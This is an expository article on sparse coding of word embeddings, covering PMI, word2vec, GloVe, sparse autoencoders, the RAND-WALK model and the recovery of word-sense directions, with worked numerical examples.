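# Sparse coding and latent-variable models of word embeddings, and whether they recover interpretable features

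## Word vectors, sparse codes and what recovery means

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its word vector. A typical vector holds about 300 numbers, which a program learns from ordinary, unlabelled text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to appear near the same words.

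In the mid-2010s, researchers began to argue that each word vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a larger set, where a direction stands for something like "clothing" or "sport". Sparse coding looks for such directions using the vectors alone. A close relative, the sparse autoencoder, later became a common tool for studying the internals of language models. Word vectors are an older and simpler case, so they are a good place to check whether such methods find anything real.

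### From counts to vectors

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Choose a window, say four words on either side, run through a large body of text, and count how often each other word falls inside the window. Raw counts mostly reward common words, since "the" turns up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

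$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that a word and a context word appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* works through an example with counts from Wikipedia, as if, for simplicity, only four words and five context words existed. The table below shows three of the five context words, with each count followed by its PMI.

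| | computer | pie | sugar | total, all five contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 → −6.70 | 442 → 4.38 | 25 → 3.30 | 486 |
| strawberry | 0 → −∞ | 60 → 4.10 | 19 → 5.51 | 80 |
| digital | 1,670 → 0.18 | 5 → −4.91 | 4 → −2.17 | 3,447 |
| information | 3,325 → 0.02 | 5 → −6.07 | 13 → −1.63 | 7,703 |
| total | 4,997 | 512 | 61 | 11,716 |

"Cherry" and "pie" make up 442 of the 11,716 pairs, a proportion of 0.0377. If the two words occurred independently, the expected proportion would be 0.0415 × 0.0437, or about 0.0018. The observed proportion is nearly 21 times the expected one, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 4.38.

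"Strawberry" and "sugar" have the highest score in the table, though they co-occur only 19 times, because PMI is biased toward rare words. Negative scores are even less reliable. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, they would co-occur by chance once in a trillion pairs, and showing that they co-occur less often than that requires an enormous corpus. Practitioners therefore often replace every negative value with zero, which also removes the −∞.

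A full row of this kind has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, so tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. Short dense vectors work better in practice. The best-known way to get them is word2vec, a software package from Google, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe. Its skip-gram method gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the target word ($w$) and one for its role as a neighbour ($c$). For each pair that really occurs in the text, such as "apricot" and "jam", the program also draws $k$ random words, perhaps "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It then adjusts the vectors to increase

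$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-w \cdot c_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The dot product of "apricot" with "jam" goes up, and its dot products with the random words go down.

This procedure doesn't compute PMI explicitly, but Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that its optimum is $w \cdot c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$. They treated each dot product as a free quantity and set the derivative of the objective to zero. Their derivation needs vectors long enough for every dot product to take its ideal value, and 300 numbers per word are far too few. Still, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) point out in *RAND-WALK* that vectors of about that length roughly reproduce PMI, and that nobody had a theoretical explanation for this.

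GloVe, the other standard embedding, works from the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, begin with ratios. In their corpus "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the figure is 0.085. "Water" and "fashion", which don't separate the two, come out close to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so if dot products match log counts, then the difference between the "ice" and "steam" vectors will carry the contrast between solid and gas. GloVe accordingly fits

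$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, $\tilde{w}_j$ is the vector of $j$ as a neighbour, and the $b$ terms soak up how common each word is. Frequent pairs count for more in the fit, up to a cap.

These embeddings became famous for their arithmetic, which is meaningful even without sparse coding. The vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lies closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Plain addition also works. For example, "Volga River" is among the nearest neighbours of "Russian" plus "river". Mikolov and colleagues explain this by noting that a word's vector is related to the logarithm of the probabilities of the words that appear near it. Adding two vectors therefore amounts to multiplying two sets of probabilities, and the product is high only for words that are likely to appear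 near both "Russian" and "river".

### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

The 300 numbers in a word vector don't clearly correspond to properties such as size or animacy. Jurafsky and Martin write that the dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation", and the words that score highest on a single dimension support this. For example, *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) lists "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval" as the top words for one dimension.

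The problem comes from the training objective. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) explain in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that word2vec and GloVe depend on the matrix of word vectors, $V$, and the matrix of context vectors, $U$, only through the product $UV$. Replacing $V$ by $CV$ and $U$ by $UC^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $C$, leaves this product unchanged. The new word vectors therefore fit the text exactly as well as the old ones, but can have different coordinates. In 300 dimensions, $C$ has 90,000 free entries. Rotating or rescaling the whole space doesn't change the cosines between words, but Carrington et al. count 45,149 remaining degrees of freedom that do.

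*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves a concrete version of the same freedom. If 300 words have linearly independent vectors in one of the two sets (none is a weighted sum of the others), you can replace those vectors with any other 300 linearly independent vectors, and some embedding that contains the replacements will have exactly the same likelihood on any text. Penalties on the length of the vectors narrow the freedom to rotations, which still mix the coordinates.

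Weighted sums hold up better. Suppose the vector for some word is exactly two parts "clothing" and one part "sport". Multiply the whole space by $C$ and both directions move, but the word is still two parts of the one and one part of the other. So it makes sense to look for directions and recipes and to ignore the axes. (With real data the sums are only approximate, and stretching the space changes which errors look large, so the dictionary that fits best can change as well.)

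Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, even if it has several senses. "Mouse", for example, has the same vector whether it means a rodent or a device for moving a cursor. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, discuss "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argue that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately. The vector for "tie" alone can't reveal those senses, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of three others. They narrow the possibilities by considering all the words together. The garment sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", so they look for one set of directions that works for the entire vocabulary.

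### The sparse coding problem

That search has a standard form. Given word vectors $v_w$, choose unit vectors $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and weights $\alpha_{w,j}$ to minimise

$$\sum_w \Big\| v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\|^2$$

subject to the rule that each word uses at most $k$ non-zero weights. The vectors $A_j$ are atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The weights for one word are its sparse code, and the atoms with non-zero weight are the code's support. Since neither the atoms nor the weights are known, algorithms usually alternate: hold the dictionary still and improve the codes, then hold the codes still and improve the dictionary. The problem is not convex, so this can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. If $k$ is 1, each word belongs to a single atom and the method is a form of clustering. Larger values of $k$ let the clusters overlap.

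Faruqui and colleagues replace the hard limit $k$ with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They turn 300-number vectors into codes of 3,000 numbers, about 91% of them zero. That leaves around 270 active weights per vector, nearly as many as the 300 numbers they describe.

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the space has dimensions, and one vector then has many possible codes even when the dictionary is known. For example, let the atoms in the plane be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $(2,2)$ is two of the first plus two of the second, or $2.83$ of the diagonal, and the diagonal code is sparser because it uses only one atom. But $(3,2)$ has three codes with two atoms each, so they tie on the number of non-zero weights. We can break the tie by taking the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights,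 which is $1$ times $(1,0)$ plus $2.83$ times the diagonal. Its sum is 3.83, and the other two have sums of 5 and 5.24. Whether the code with the smallest sum is also the true one depends on the angles between atoms and the number in use at once.

The method comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, 1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They conjectured that any natural image can be described by a few descriptors from a large set. To test this, they trained 192 "basis functions" (atoms, in the present vocabulary) on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, minimising squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many atoms. Most of the resulting atoms were localised, oriented edges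 much like the ones the cells prefer. Principal components analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, does not produce such atoms. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined the case where there are more atoms than input dimensions.

Olshausen and Field also reported two checks in their 1996 letter. In the first, they made artificial images from components they had chosen, some of them overlapping, and the algorithm recovered those components. In the second, they applied the sparsity penalty to the photographs using random, untrained basis functions. The resulting codes already looked sparse, though less so than the trained ones. Their kurtosis, which is higher when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 7, compared with 20 after training. A sparse-looking code is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a method has found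 the right directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

Classical sparse coding has to solve a small optimisation problem for every input. In Olshausen and Field's version, overlapping atoms compete over many steps until the code settles down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a shortcut. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the design they used at the AI company Anthropic, where the input $x$ is a vector of activity from inside a language model. An encoder computes the code in one step and a decoder rebuilds the input from it:

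$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others as they are. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, and $f(x)$ is the sparse code, whose entries researchers call features. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the code. The penalty multiplies each entry by the length of its atom. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the entries and lengthening the atoms to match.

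In an SAE, each feature switches on according to its own weighted sum of the input, and no later step determines which of several overlapping features should account for that input. An SAE could therefore have a good dictionary and still assign poor codes.

### Three kinds of success

People mean different things when they say that sparse coding "works". The weakest claim is that the atoms reconstruct the word vectors with little error. This is easy to measure but means little on its own. The 300 coordinate axes reconstruct every vector perfectly, and so does a dictionary with one atom per word, where each code has a single non-zero weight, but we learn nothing about language from either. Good reconstruction is informative only when the dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary and each code uses few atoms, because many words must then share each atom. That is why Arora and colleagues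 used only about 2,000 atoms.

A different claim is that people find the atoms meaningful. Researchers test it by showing judges the top words for one atom plus an intruder and asking them to pick out the intruder, or by having a language model rate how well a description fits the text that activates a feature. These tests measure a useful property, but a set of atoms could pass them and still be one of many equally coherent ways to divide the same vocabulary.

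Recovery is the strongest claim, that the atoms are the directions that generated the data. Olshausen and Field could check this directly on artificial data because they knew the generating directions. For text, those directions are unknown. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary, so they use the training loss, which measures reconstruction and sparsity, as a proxy. The case for recovery from real vectors therefore has to be indirect. It needs a plausible model of how the vectors arose, a proof that the sparse solution is unique under that model, and some evidence that the data satisfy the proof's assumptions.

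Opinions about what sparse coding finds in word vectors fall into roughly four camps. The first, which includes Arora and colleagues, holds that the directions are real, that they follow from the way topics produce words, and that sparse coding can approximately recover them. The second treats sparse codes as a useful description and makes no claim about where they come from. Faruqui and colleagues, for example, chose the length of their codes by performance on a word-similarity test, which is a sensible way to choose a tool but doesn't show how many concepts there are. The third camp explains the origin of the linear structure differently. Pennington and colleagues lend this view some support, because they derive meaningful directions from ratios of word co-occurrence counts without assuming sparsity. The fourth and most sceptical camp holds that the method imposes the structure it finds,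 because an algorithm that must return sparse codes will return them for nearly any input.

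## The random-walk model of text behind word vectors

Arora and colleagues propose a generative model called RAND-WALK, which is a recipe for producing text at random, to explain why vectors of only about 300 numbers roughly reproduce PMI. They show that in text produced this way, PMI is approximately an inner product of short vectors.

### How the model generates text

At each position $t$ in a text there is a discourse vector $c_t$, a hidden point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions that stands for the current subject. Each word $w$ has a fixed vector $v_w$, also hidden. The word at position $t$ is random, with probabilities

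$$\Pr[w \mid c_t] = \frac{\exp(\langle c_t, v_w\rangle)}{Z_{c_t}}, \qquad Z_c = \sum_{w} \exp(\langle c, v_w\rangle)$$

where the normalising sum $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discourse vector then takes a small random step, and the process repeats. While $c_t$ points toward cooking, say, the likely words are those whose vectors point roughly the same way. If one word's inner product with $c_t$ exceeds another's by 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely to appear. Mnih and Hinton had used this exponential formula in 2007, but without the random walk.

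The model assumes that words are independent once the discourse is fixed. In the model, "cherry" and "pie" occur together only because the same subjects make both likely. This assumption lets the proof multiply two simple probabilities, but it leaves out grammar. In real text, "she" makes "thinks" more likely than "think", which RAND-WALK cannot represent.

The discourse vector must also drift slowly. Arora and colleagues limit each step to a length of $\epsilon_2/\sqrt{d}$, for some small $\epsilon_2$. Word vectors have lengths of order $\sqrt{d}$, so one step changes any inner product by at most order $\epsilon_2$, and neighbouring words come from almost the same discourse vector. With $d = 300$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$, the discourse vector would need at least 270 words to turn through a right angle, even if every step went in the same direction. Real articles often change subject faster.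 Arora and colleagues allow occasional big jumps, arguing that these affect too few neighbouring pairs to matter.

The model assumes that over a long text, the discourse vector visits all parts of the sphere equally often. This is a strong assumption about a corpus like Wikipedia, but it makes it possible to average over the whole sphere in the proof.

The last assumption is that each word vector is an independent random draw $v = s \cdot \hat v$, where the coordinates of $\hat v$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ is a random scale with a fixed upper limit of perhaps 5. Together, such vectors have no preferred direction, a property known as isotropy. The scale $s$ varies because more frequent words have longer vectors, as the derivation will show. Isotropy requires far more words than dimensions, since a few hundred vectors can't spread evenly over a space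 with tens of thousands of dimensions. This gives low dimension a role in the theory, whereas earlier accounts had treated it as a practical choice.

### From the model to PMI

Take two adjacent words $w$ and $w'$, produced by the discourse vectors $c$ and $c'$. Because the words are independent given the discourse, their joint probability is an average over the hidden vectors:

$$p(w,w') = \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\left[\frac{\exp(\langle v_w, c\rangle)}{Z_c}\cdot\frac{\exp(\langle v_{w'}, c'\rangle)}{Z_{c'}}\right]$$

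The normalising sums make this hard to calculate, since each has a term for every word in the vocabulary. The key lemma is that $Z_c$ is nearly the same number $Z$ for almost every $c$. If we fix $c$ and treat the word vectors as random, each inner product $\langle v_w, c\rangle$ is a normal variable with variance $s^2$, and $Z_c$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms, one per word. Its mean is $n\,\mathbb{E}[\exp(s^2/2)]$, which doesn't depend on the direction of $c$. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of the mean, shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

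The constants hidden in that statement matter in practice. For a vocabulary of 68,430 words, the size Arora and colleagues used, the scatter is about 0.5% if every word has $s = 1$. If every word has $s = 3$, it is about 34%, because a few words with large inner products dominate the sum.

Once $Z_c$ and $Z_{c'}$ are replaced by $Z$, slow drift allows us to put $c$ in place of $c'$ as well, and the two exponentials merge:

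$$p(w,w') \approx \frac{1}{Z^2}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\exp(\langle v_w + v_{w'}, c\rangle)\big]$$

Only the average over $c$ remains. In many dimensions, the inner product of a fixed vector $u$ with a random point on the unit sphere behaves almost like a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\|u\|^2/d$. The average of $\exp(X)$ for a normal $X$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ is $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$. Setting $u = v_w + v_{w'}$ gives the joint probability, and the same argument for one word gives its frequency:

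$$\log p(w,w') = \frac{\|v_w+v_{w'}\|^2}{2d} - 2\log Z \pm \epsilon, \qquad \log p(w) = \frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2d} - \log Z \pm \epsilon$$

PMI is the first of these minus the frequency terms for $w$ and $w'$. The squared lengths cancel, and so does $\log Z$:

$$\text{PMI}(w,w') = \frac{\langle v_w, v_{w'}\rangle}{d} \pm O(\epsilon)$$

These values use natural logarithms, so they are about 0.69 times the base-2 values in the table of cherries and pies. In a window of $q$ words, the pair can occupy $q(q-1)/2$ positions, which adds the constant $\log(q(q-1)/2)$ to the formula. *Using k-way Co-occurrences for Learning Word Embeddings* (2017) extends the theorem from pairs to groups of $k$ words.

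For a worked case, let $d = 300$ and $\log Z = 12$, and suppose two words have vectors with squared lengths 600 and 1,200 and an inner product of 420, which is a cosine of about 0.5. Then:

- The frequencies are $\exp(1 - 12)$ and $\exp(2 - 12)$, or about 17 and 45 occurrences per million words.
- The squared length of the sum is $600 + 1{,}200 + 2 \times 420 = 2{,}640$, so $\log p(w,w') = 4.4 - 24 = -19.6$. That is about 3.1 occurrences per billion adjacent pairs.
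- By chance, the pair would occur about 0.76 times per billion.
- The ratio is about 4.1, whose logarithm is 1.4, and the short formula gives the same answer: $420/300 = 1.4$.

The theorem has one awkward consequence, which is that a matrix of inner products can't have negative eigenvalues, while a real PMI matrix can.

### What the formulas explain about existing methods

The joint-probability formula also yields a way to train word vectors. If $X_{w,w'}$ is the number of times two words occur together, then maximising the likelihood of the counts is approximately the same as minimising

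$$\sum_{w,w'} X_{w,w'}\big(\log X_{w,w'} - \|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2 - C\big)^2$$

where the trained vectors have absorbed the factor $1/2d$. Frequent pairs get more weight because their counts are more reliable, although Arora and colleagues cap the weight, possibly because words like "the" fit the model badly.

The RAND-WALK objective is close to GloVe's. Expanding the squared norm in it gives an inner product plus one term for each word. GloVe has the same structure, with a free bias for each word. In RAND-WALK the bias is the squared length of the word's vector, so there are fewer parameters to fit.

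The model also explains CBOW, a variant of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of the preceding words' vectors. If the discourse stays fixed over a short window and $Z_c$ is constant, the most probable discourse vector given the words in the window points in the same direction as the sum of their vectors. CBOW's averaging therefore estimates the current subject.

### Why the error can be as large as PMI

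The theorem's error $\epsilon$ comes from variation in $Z_c$, the normal approximation and the drift of the discourse. Drift is the most troublesome because its contribution doesn't shrink as the vocabulary or the dimension grows.

An error that hardly matters for the joint probability can be serious for PMI, because the large terms cancel when we compute PMI but the errors may not. In the worked case, the squared length contributes 4.4 to $\log p(w,w')$, so an error of 0.2 is minor. But most pairs of words are unrelated, and two random vectors with the lengths in that example would typically have an inner product of about ±49. Their PMI would then be about ±0.16, which is smaller in size than the error.

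The same difference appears in real text. Arora and colleagues report an average weighted error of 5% when they fit the joint-probability formula and 17% when they fit PMI.

To solve "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program looks for the word $x$ that minimises $\|v_{man} - v_{woman} - v_{king} + v_x\|^2$. Expanding this expression gives six inner products, each of which only roughly matches its PMI. The best answer usually beats the runner-up by a small margin, so it is puzzling that the method works despite errors of this size.

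The explanation relies on the word vectors having low dimension. It starts from the same kind of ratios as GloVe, here how much more likely each word is to appear near "man" than near "woman". It assumes that all pairs in the same relation share one pattern of ratios, apart from noise. By the PMI theorem, the logarithm of each ratio is roughly the inner product of that word's vector with $v_{man} - v_{woman}$, divided by $d$. So the difference vector's 300 unknown numbers must satisfy 68,430 noisy equations, one for each word.

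This is a linear regression with far more equations than unknowns, so much of the noise averages out. Under the paper's conditions, averaging multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants, or about one fifteenth for these sizes. Adding dimensions adds unknowns and weakens the averaging. The training never involves analogies, so the usual explanation that smaller models generalise better doesn't apply here.

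The argument works only if the word vectors spread out enough in every direction to determine all 300 unknowns, and if the noise doesn't line up with the directions in which the vectors vary. The shared pattern of ratios is also an extra assumption about language that doesn't follow from the random walk. The argument does explain how a pattern that is faint in the individual PMI values can be clear in the vectors.

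### How well the model fits real text

Arora and colleagues trained their vectors on the English Wikipedia of March 2015, which has about 3 billion words. They kept the 68,430 words that occur at least 1,000 times and counted neighbours up to ten words away on either side.

For each analogy relation, they found the single direction that best fits the difference vectors of all its pairs. The average cosine between a difference vector and that direction was 0.51, so a shared direction exists, but only about a quarter of the squared length lies along it. The rest is specific to each pair. On Google's analogy test, the RAND-WALK vectors scored 71%, compared with 73% for GloVe, 74% for CBOW and 70% for skip-gram. The RAND-WALK vectors scored lower on grammatical analogies (61%) than on analogies of meaning (84%), as one would expect from a model that ignores word order.

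The theory also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. The correlation was 0.75, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the training objective has no separate bias terms and so the vector lengths have to account for frequency. The correlation was much weaker in the other embeddings.

To test how evenly the word vectors spread, the authors calculated the singular values of their matrix, which measure how far the vectors extend in different directions. The smallest was 11 and the quadratic mean was 34.3, a ratio of about 3. The ratios were 1.4 for GloVe, 3.1 for skip-gram and 10.1 for CBOW. A modest ratio means that no direction is nearly empty, as the analogy argument requires, but a few directions could still have far too much variation.

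They tested the normalising sum by computing $Z_c$ for 1,000 random directions. Most of the values fell between 0.9 and 1.1 times their mean, but this supports the lemma less than it appears to, because the result depends heavily on the length of $c$. They set that length so that its product with the average word vector's length was 4. In 300 dimensions, a typical inner product is then about 0.23, so most terms in the sum lie between 0.8 and 1.26, and the total can vary only slightly. The training formula implies a much longer $c$. Since the trained vectors absorb the factor $1/2d$, a discourse vector of length 1 in the model has a length of about 24 on their scale, while the test used about 1.8. At the longer length, the average word has $s$ of about 3.2, and even perfectly isotropic vectors would give an unsteady sum with this vocabulary. The small error in the fitted joint probabilities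 is therefore better evidence for the model than the histogram of $Z_c$.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined the RAND-WALK vectors and several other embeddings, and found that none was isotropic. The average of all the RAND-WALK vectors has length 0.70, compared with an average individual length of 2.27. If the directions were random, the average of so many vectors would be close to zero. After they subtracted this average, much of the remaining variation lay in about ten of the 300 dimensions.

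The common vector probably accounts for most of the spread in the histogram. At the length of $c$ used there, it would make $Z_c$ vary by about 7% between random directions of $c$, compared with about 0.1% for isotropic vectors.

Random directions rarely line up with the few dominant ones, so Mu and Viswanath looked along the principal directions of the word vectors and divided the smallest $Z_c$ by the largest. Perfectly isotropic vectors would score 1. Word2vec vectors scored 0.7 and GloVe vectors only 0.065, so for GloVe $Z_c$ was about 15 times larger in one direction than in another. Removing the common vector and the top two or three directions raised the scores to 0.95 for word2vec and 0.6 for GloVe. It also raised RAND-WALK's score on a standard test of word similarity from 65.9 to 74.4. The top two directions mostly reflect word frequency, so the departure from isotropy seems to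 have little to do with subject matter.

Researchers still use this ratio to measure isotropy, for example for sentence vectors in *SemPA* (2026). The context-dependent word vectors of modern language models are not isotropic. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) calls it well established that they lie mostly in a limited part of the space.

### How much isotropy the proof needs

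Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, object that the theory treats word vectors as random and uniformly distributed, when real skip-gram vectors are not. They derive analogies from co-occurrence statistics without that assumption.

The objection is fair to the model as first stated, but the PMI theorem doesn't depend on Gaussian vectors. Its only requirements for the word vectors are that their lengths be limited and that $Z_c$ be nearly constant for most $c$. Drawing the vectors at random is one way to guarantee the second condition. Arora and colleagues therefore offer a weaker set of assumptions, which drops the random draws but keeps the nearly constant $Z_c$ and the random-like singular values. Under these assumptions, related words can form clusters.

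Mu and Viswanath reply that the measured singular values don't support the proof, which needs a limit on the largest one, because the original paper compared only the smallest with the average. They fill the gap with a theorem that allows each word vector to be the sum of a common vector, components along a few dominant directions, and an isotropic remainder. As long as the dominant components aren't too large, PMI still approaches $\langle v_w, v_{w'}\rangle/d$ as the vocabulary grows. The relevant measure of their size has to be small compared with the dimension, and it was about 40 for both word2vec and GloVe, against a dimension of 300.

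### Sparsity is a separate assumption

In RAND-WALK, every direction in the space represents a possible discourse, and the words it makes most likely are those whose vectors have the largest inner products with it. But the model doesn't treat some directions as more basic than others. Like word2vec and GloVe, it is unaffected by a rotation of the whole space. Its co-author Tengyu Ma notes in lecture slides that its coordinates therefore need not mean anything like gender or age.

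Ma then adds a sparsity assumption, under which each word uses five of 2,000 basis vectors. This assumption makes the basis directions identifiable under suitable conditions. The team adds sparsity in the same way in its work on word senses, which uses a Gaussian variant of the model.

The original assumption of random draws conflicts with sparsity. Independent Gaussian vectors share no hidden directions, so a dictionary fitted to them would reflect only chance patterns in the sample. The weaker version removes the conflict, but it doesn't make sparsity any more likely. $Z_c$ can be nearly constant both for vectors that each combine five of 2,000 atoms and for vectors with no atoms, so the tests of RAND-WALK can't distinguish the two.

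## Word senses as weighted sums of recoverable directions

RAND-WALK fits text equally well with or without atoms, so the case for atoms needs other evidence. Arora and colleagues look for it in ambiguous words. They claim that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. They also claim that a single dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, shared by the whole vocabulary, contains rough versions of those sense vectors, and that sparse coding can find them. This second claim could be false even if the first is true.

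### A word's vector and its contexts

The proof of the first claim uses a variant of the random walk. The model draws the discourse vector $c$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$, then keeps it fixed for a window of $n$ words. Word probabilities have the same exponential form as before. But $c$ now varies in length, so the normalising sum can't be constant, and the proof assumes that it depends only on that length:

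$$Z_c \approx Z\exp\big(\tfrac{a}{2}\|c\|^2\big)$$

for some constant $a$. Now suppose we see one word, $w$, and want to guess the discourse. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\langle v_w, c\rangle - \tfrac{a}{2}\|c\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c\big)$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $(\Sigma^{-1}+aI)^{-1}v_w$. If we see the whole window, every word adds its own inner product and its own copy of the length term, so the mean becomes $(\Sigma^{-1}+naI)^{-1}\sum_i v_{w_i}$.

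The guess from $w$ alone has to equal the average of the guesses from full windows, taken over all the windows that contain $w$. Let $u_w$ be the average word vector in those windows. Then

$$(\Sigma^{-1}+aI)^{-1}v_w \approx n(\Sigma^{-1}+naI)^{-1}u_w$$

and therefore

$$v_w \approx A\,u_w, \qquad A = n(\Sigma^{-1}+aI)(\Sigma^{-1}+naI)^{-1}$$

This is the first theorem. The matrix $A$ does not depend on $w$, so the same linear map turns the average context of any word into that word's vector.

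The map $A$ matters because a plain average of contexts is a poor word vector. Along a direction in which the discourse has variance $\sigma^2$, $A$ multiplies the average by $n(1+a\sigma^2)/(1+na\sigma^2)$. With $n = 10$, this factor is about 9.2 if $a\sigma^2$ is 0.01 and about 1.8 if it is 1. So $A$ gives less weight to directions along which all text varies a lot and more weight to the more unusual ones.

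### From contexts to senses

The second theorem follows almost at once. Suppose a fraction $p_1$ of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and the remaining $p_2$ are about drawn matches. The average context of "tie" is then $p_1u_1 + p_2u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the average contexts of the two senses. Apply $A$:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx A(p_1u_1+p_2u_2) = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors the two senses would have had if writers had always spelled them differently. The argument assumes that this respelling wouldn't change $A$ or the other word vectors, which is reasonable for one word in a large vocabulary. It doesn't require the sense vectors to be at right angles. The average describes the word over a whole corpus, so, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, we can't tell from it which sense a particular occurrence has.

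Suppose a word has two senses, one used three times as often as the other, and for simplicity let their vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ be perpendicular and have length 1. The word's vector is then $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2$. Its length is 0.79, and its cosines with the two senses are 0.95 and 0.32. The rarer sense contributes a tenth of the squared length, so it is weak but probably detectable.

If a word has a rare sense that accounts for 5% of its uses, the word's vector is $0.95v_1 + 0.05v_2$, and its cosine with the rare sense's vector $v_2$ is only 0.053. Two unrelated random vectors in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.058. The rare sense supplies 0.3% of the word vector's squared length, so small training errors could hide it.

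That may be too pessimistic. In the first version of their paper, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of words and fitted both weights freely, without assuming that they followed frequency. The weight on the commoner word stayed near 1, while the weight on the rarer one fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. For vectors trained to fit PMI, they could explain why. Consider a context word that appears only near the rarer of the two merged words. Merging doesn't change how often the pair occurs, but it increases the frequency that PMI divides by, so

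$$\text{PMI}(\chi, w_{\text{merged}}) = \text{PMI}(\chi, w_2) - \log(1+1/r)$$

where $\chi$ is the context word and $r$ is the frequency of the rarer word divided by that of the commoner one. For a sense with 5% of the uses the drop is $\ln 20$, or 3.0. For one with 0.1% it is only 6.9. The weight on the rare sense comes out as $1 - c\log(1+1/r)$, with a small constant $c$ that depends on the word. If $c$ were 0.2, say, the 5% sense would keep a weight of 0.4 and be easy to see.

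Both derivations express the vector as a weighted sum, but they give different weights. The one with logarithmic weights assumes that the merged words share almost no contexts, which fits random pairs of words better than the related senses of a real word.

### Testing the sum

Nobody knows the true sense vectors of "tie", so Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words whose senses were known. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of both with one new token (a pseudoword), retrained the embedding, and compared the new vector with the frequency-weighted sum of the two original vectors. They did this with 10, 1,000 and 30,000 pairs.

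| | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND-WALK vectors, cosine | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GloVe, cosine | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| RAND-WALK vectors, relative error | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| GloVe, relative error | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Merging 30,000 pairs makes nearly every word in the vocabulary ambiguous, including the context words that training depends on. Given that, the prediction's accuracy is impressive. The drop for the RAND-WALK vectors at 1,000 pairs is harder to excuse, since most of the vocabulary is still unmerged then.

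The cosines are stronger evidence about the more common word in a pair than about the rarer one. If one word is ten times as frequent as the other, and their vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the predicted sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the more common word's vector. A theory that ignored the rarer word would do almost as well on such a pair. The experiment in the paper's first version is more informative about the rarer word. The pseudoword's vector had an average cosine of 0.97 with the plane through the two original vectors, and the fitted weights showed that the rarer word made a real contribution.

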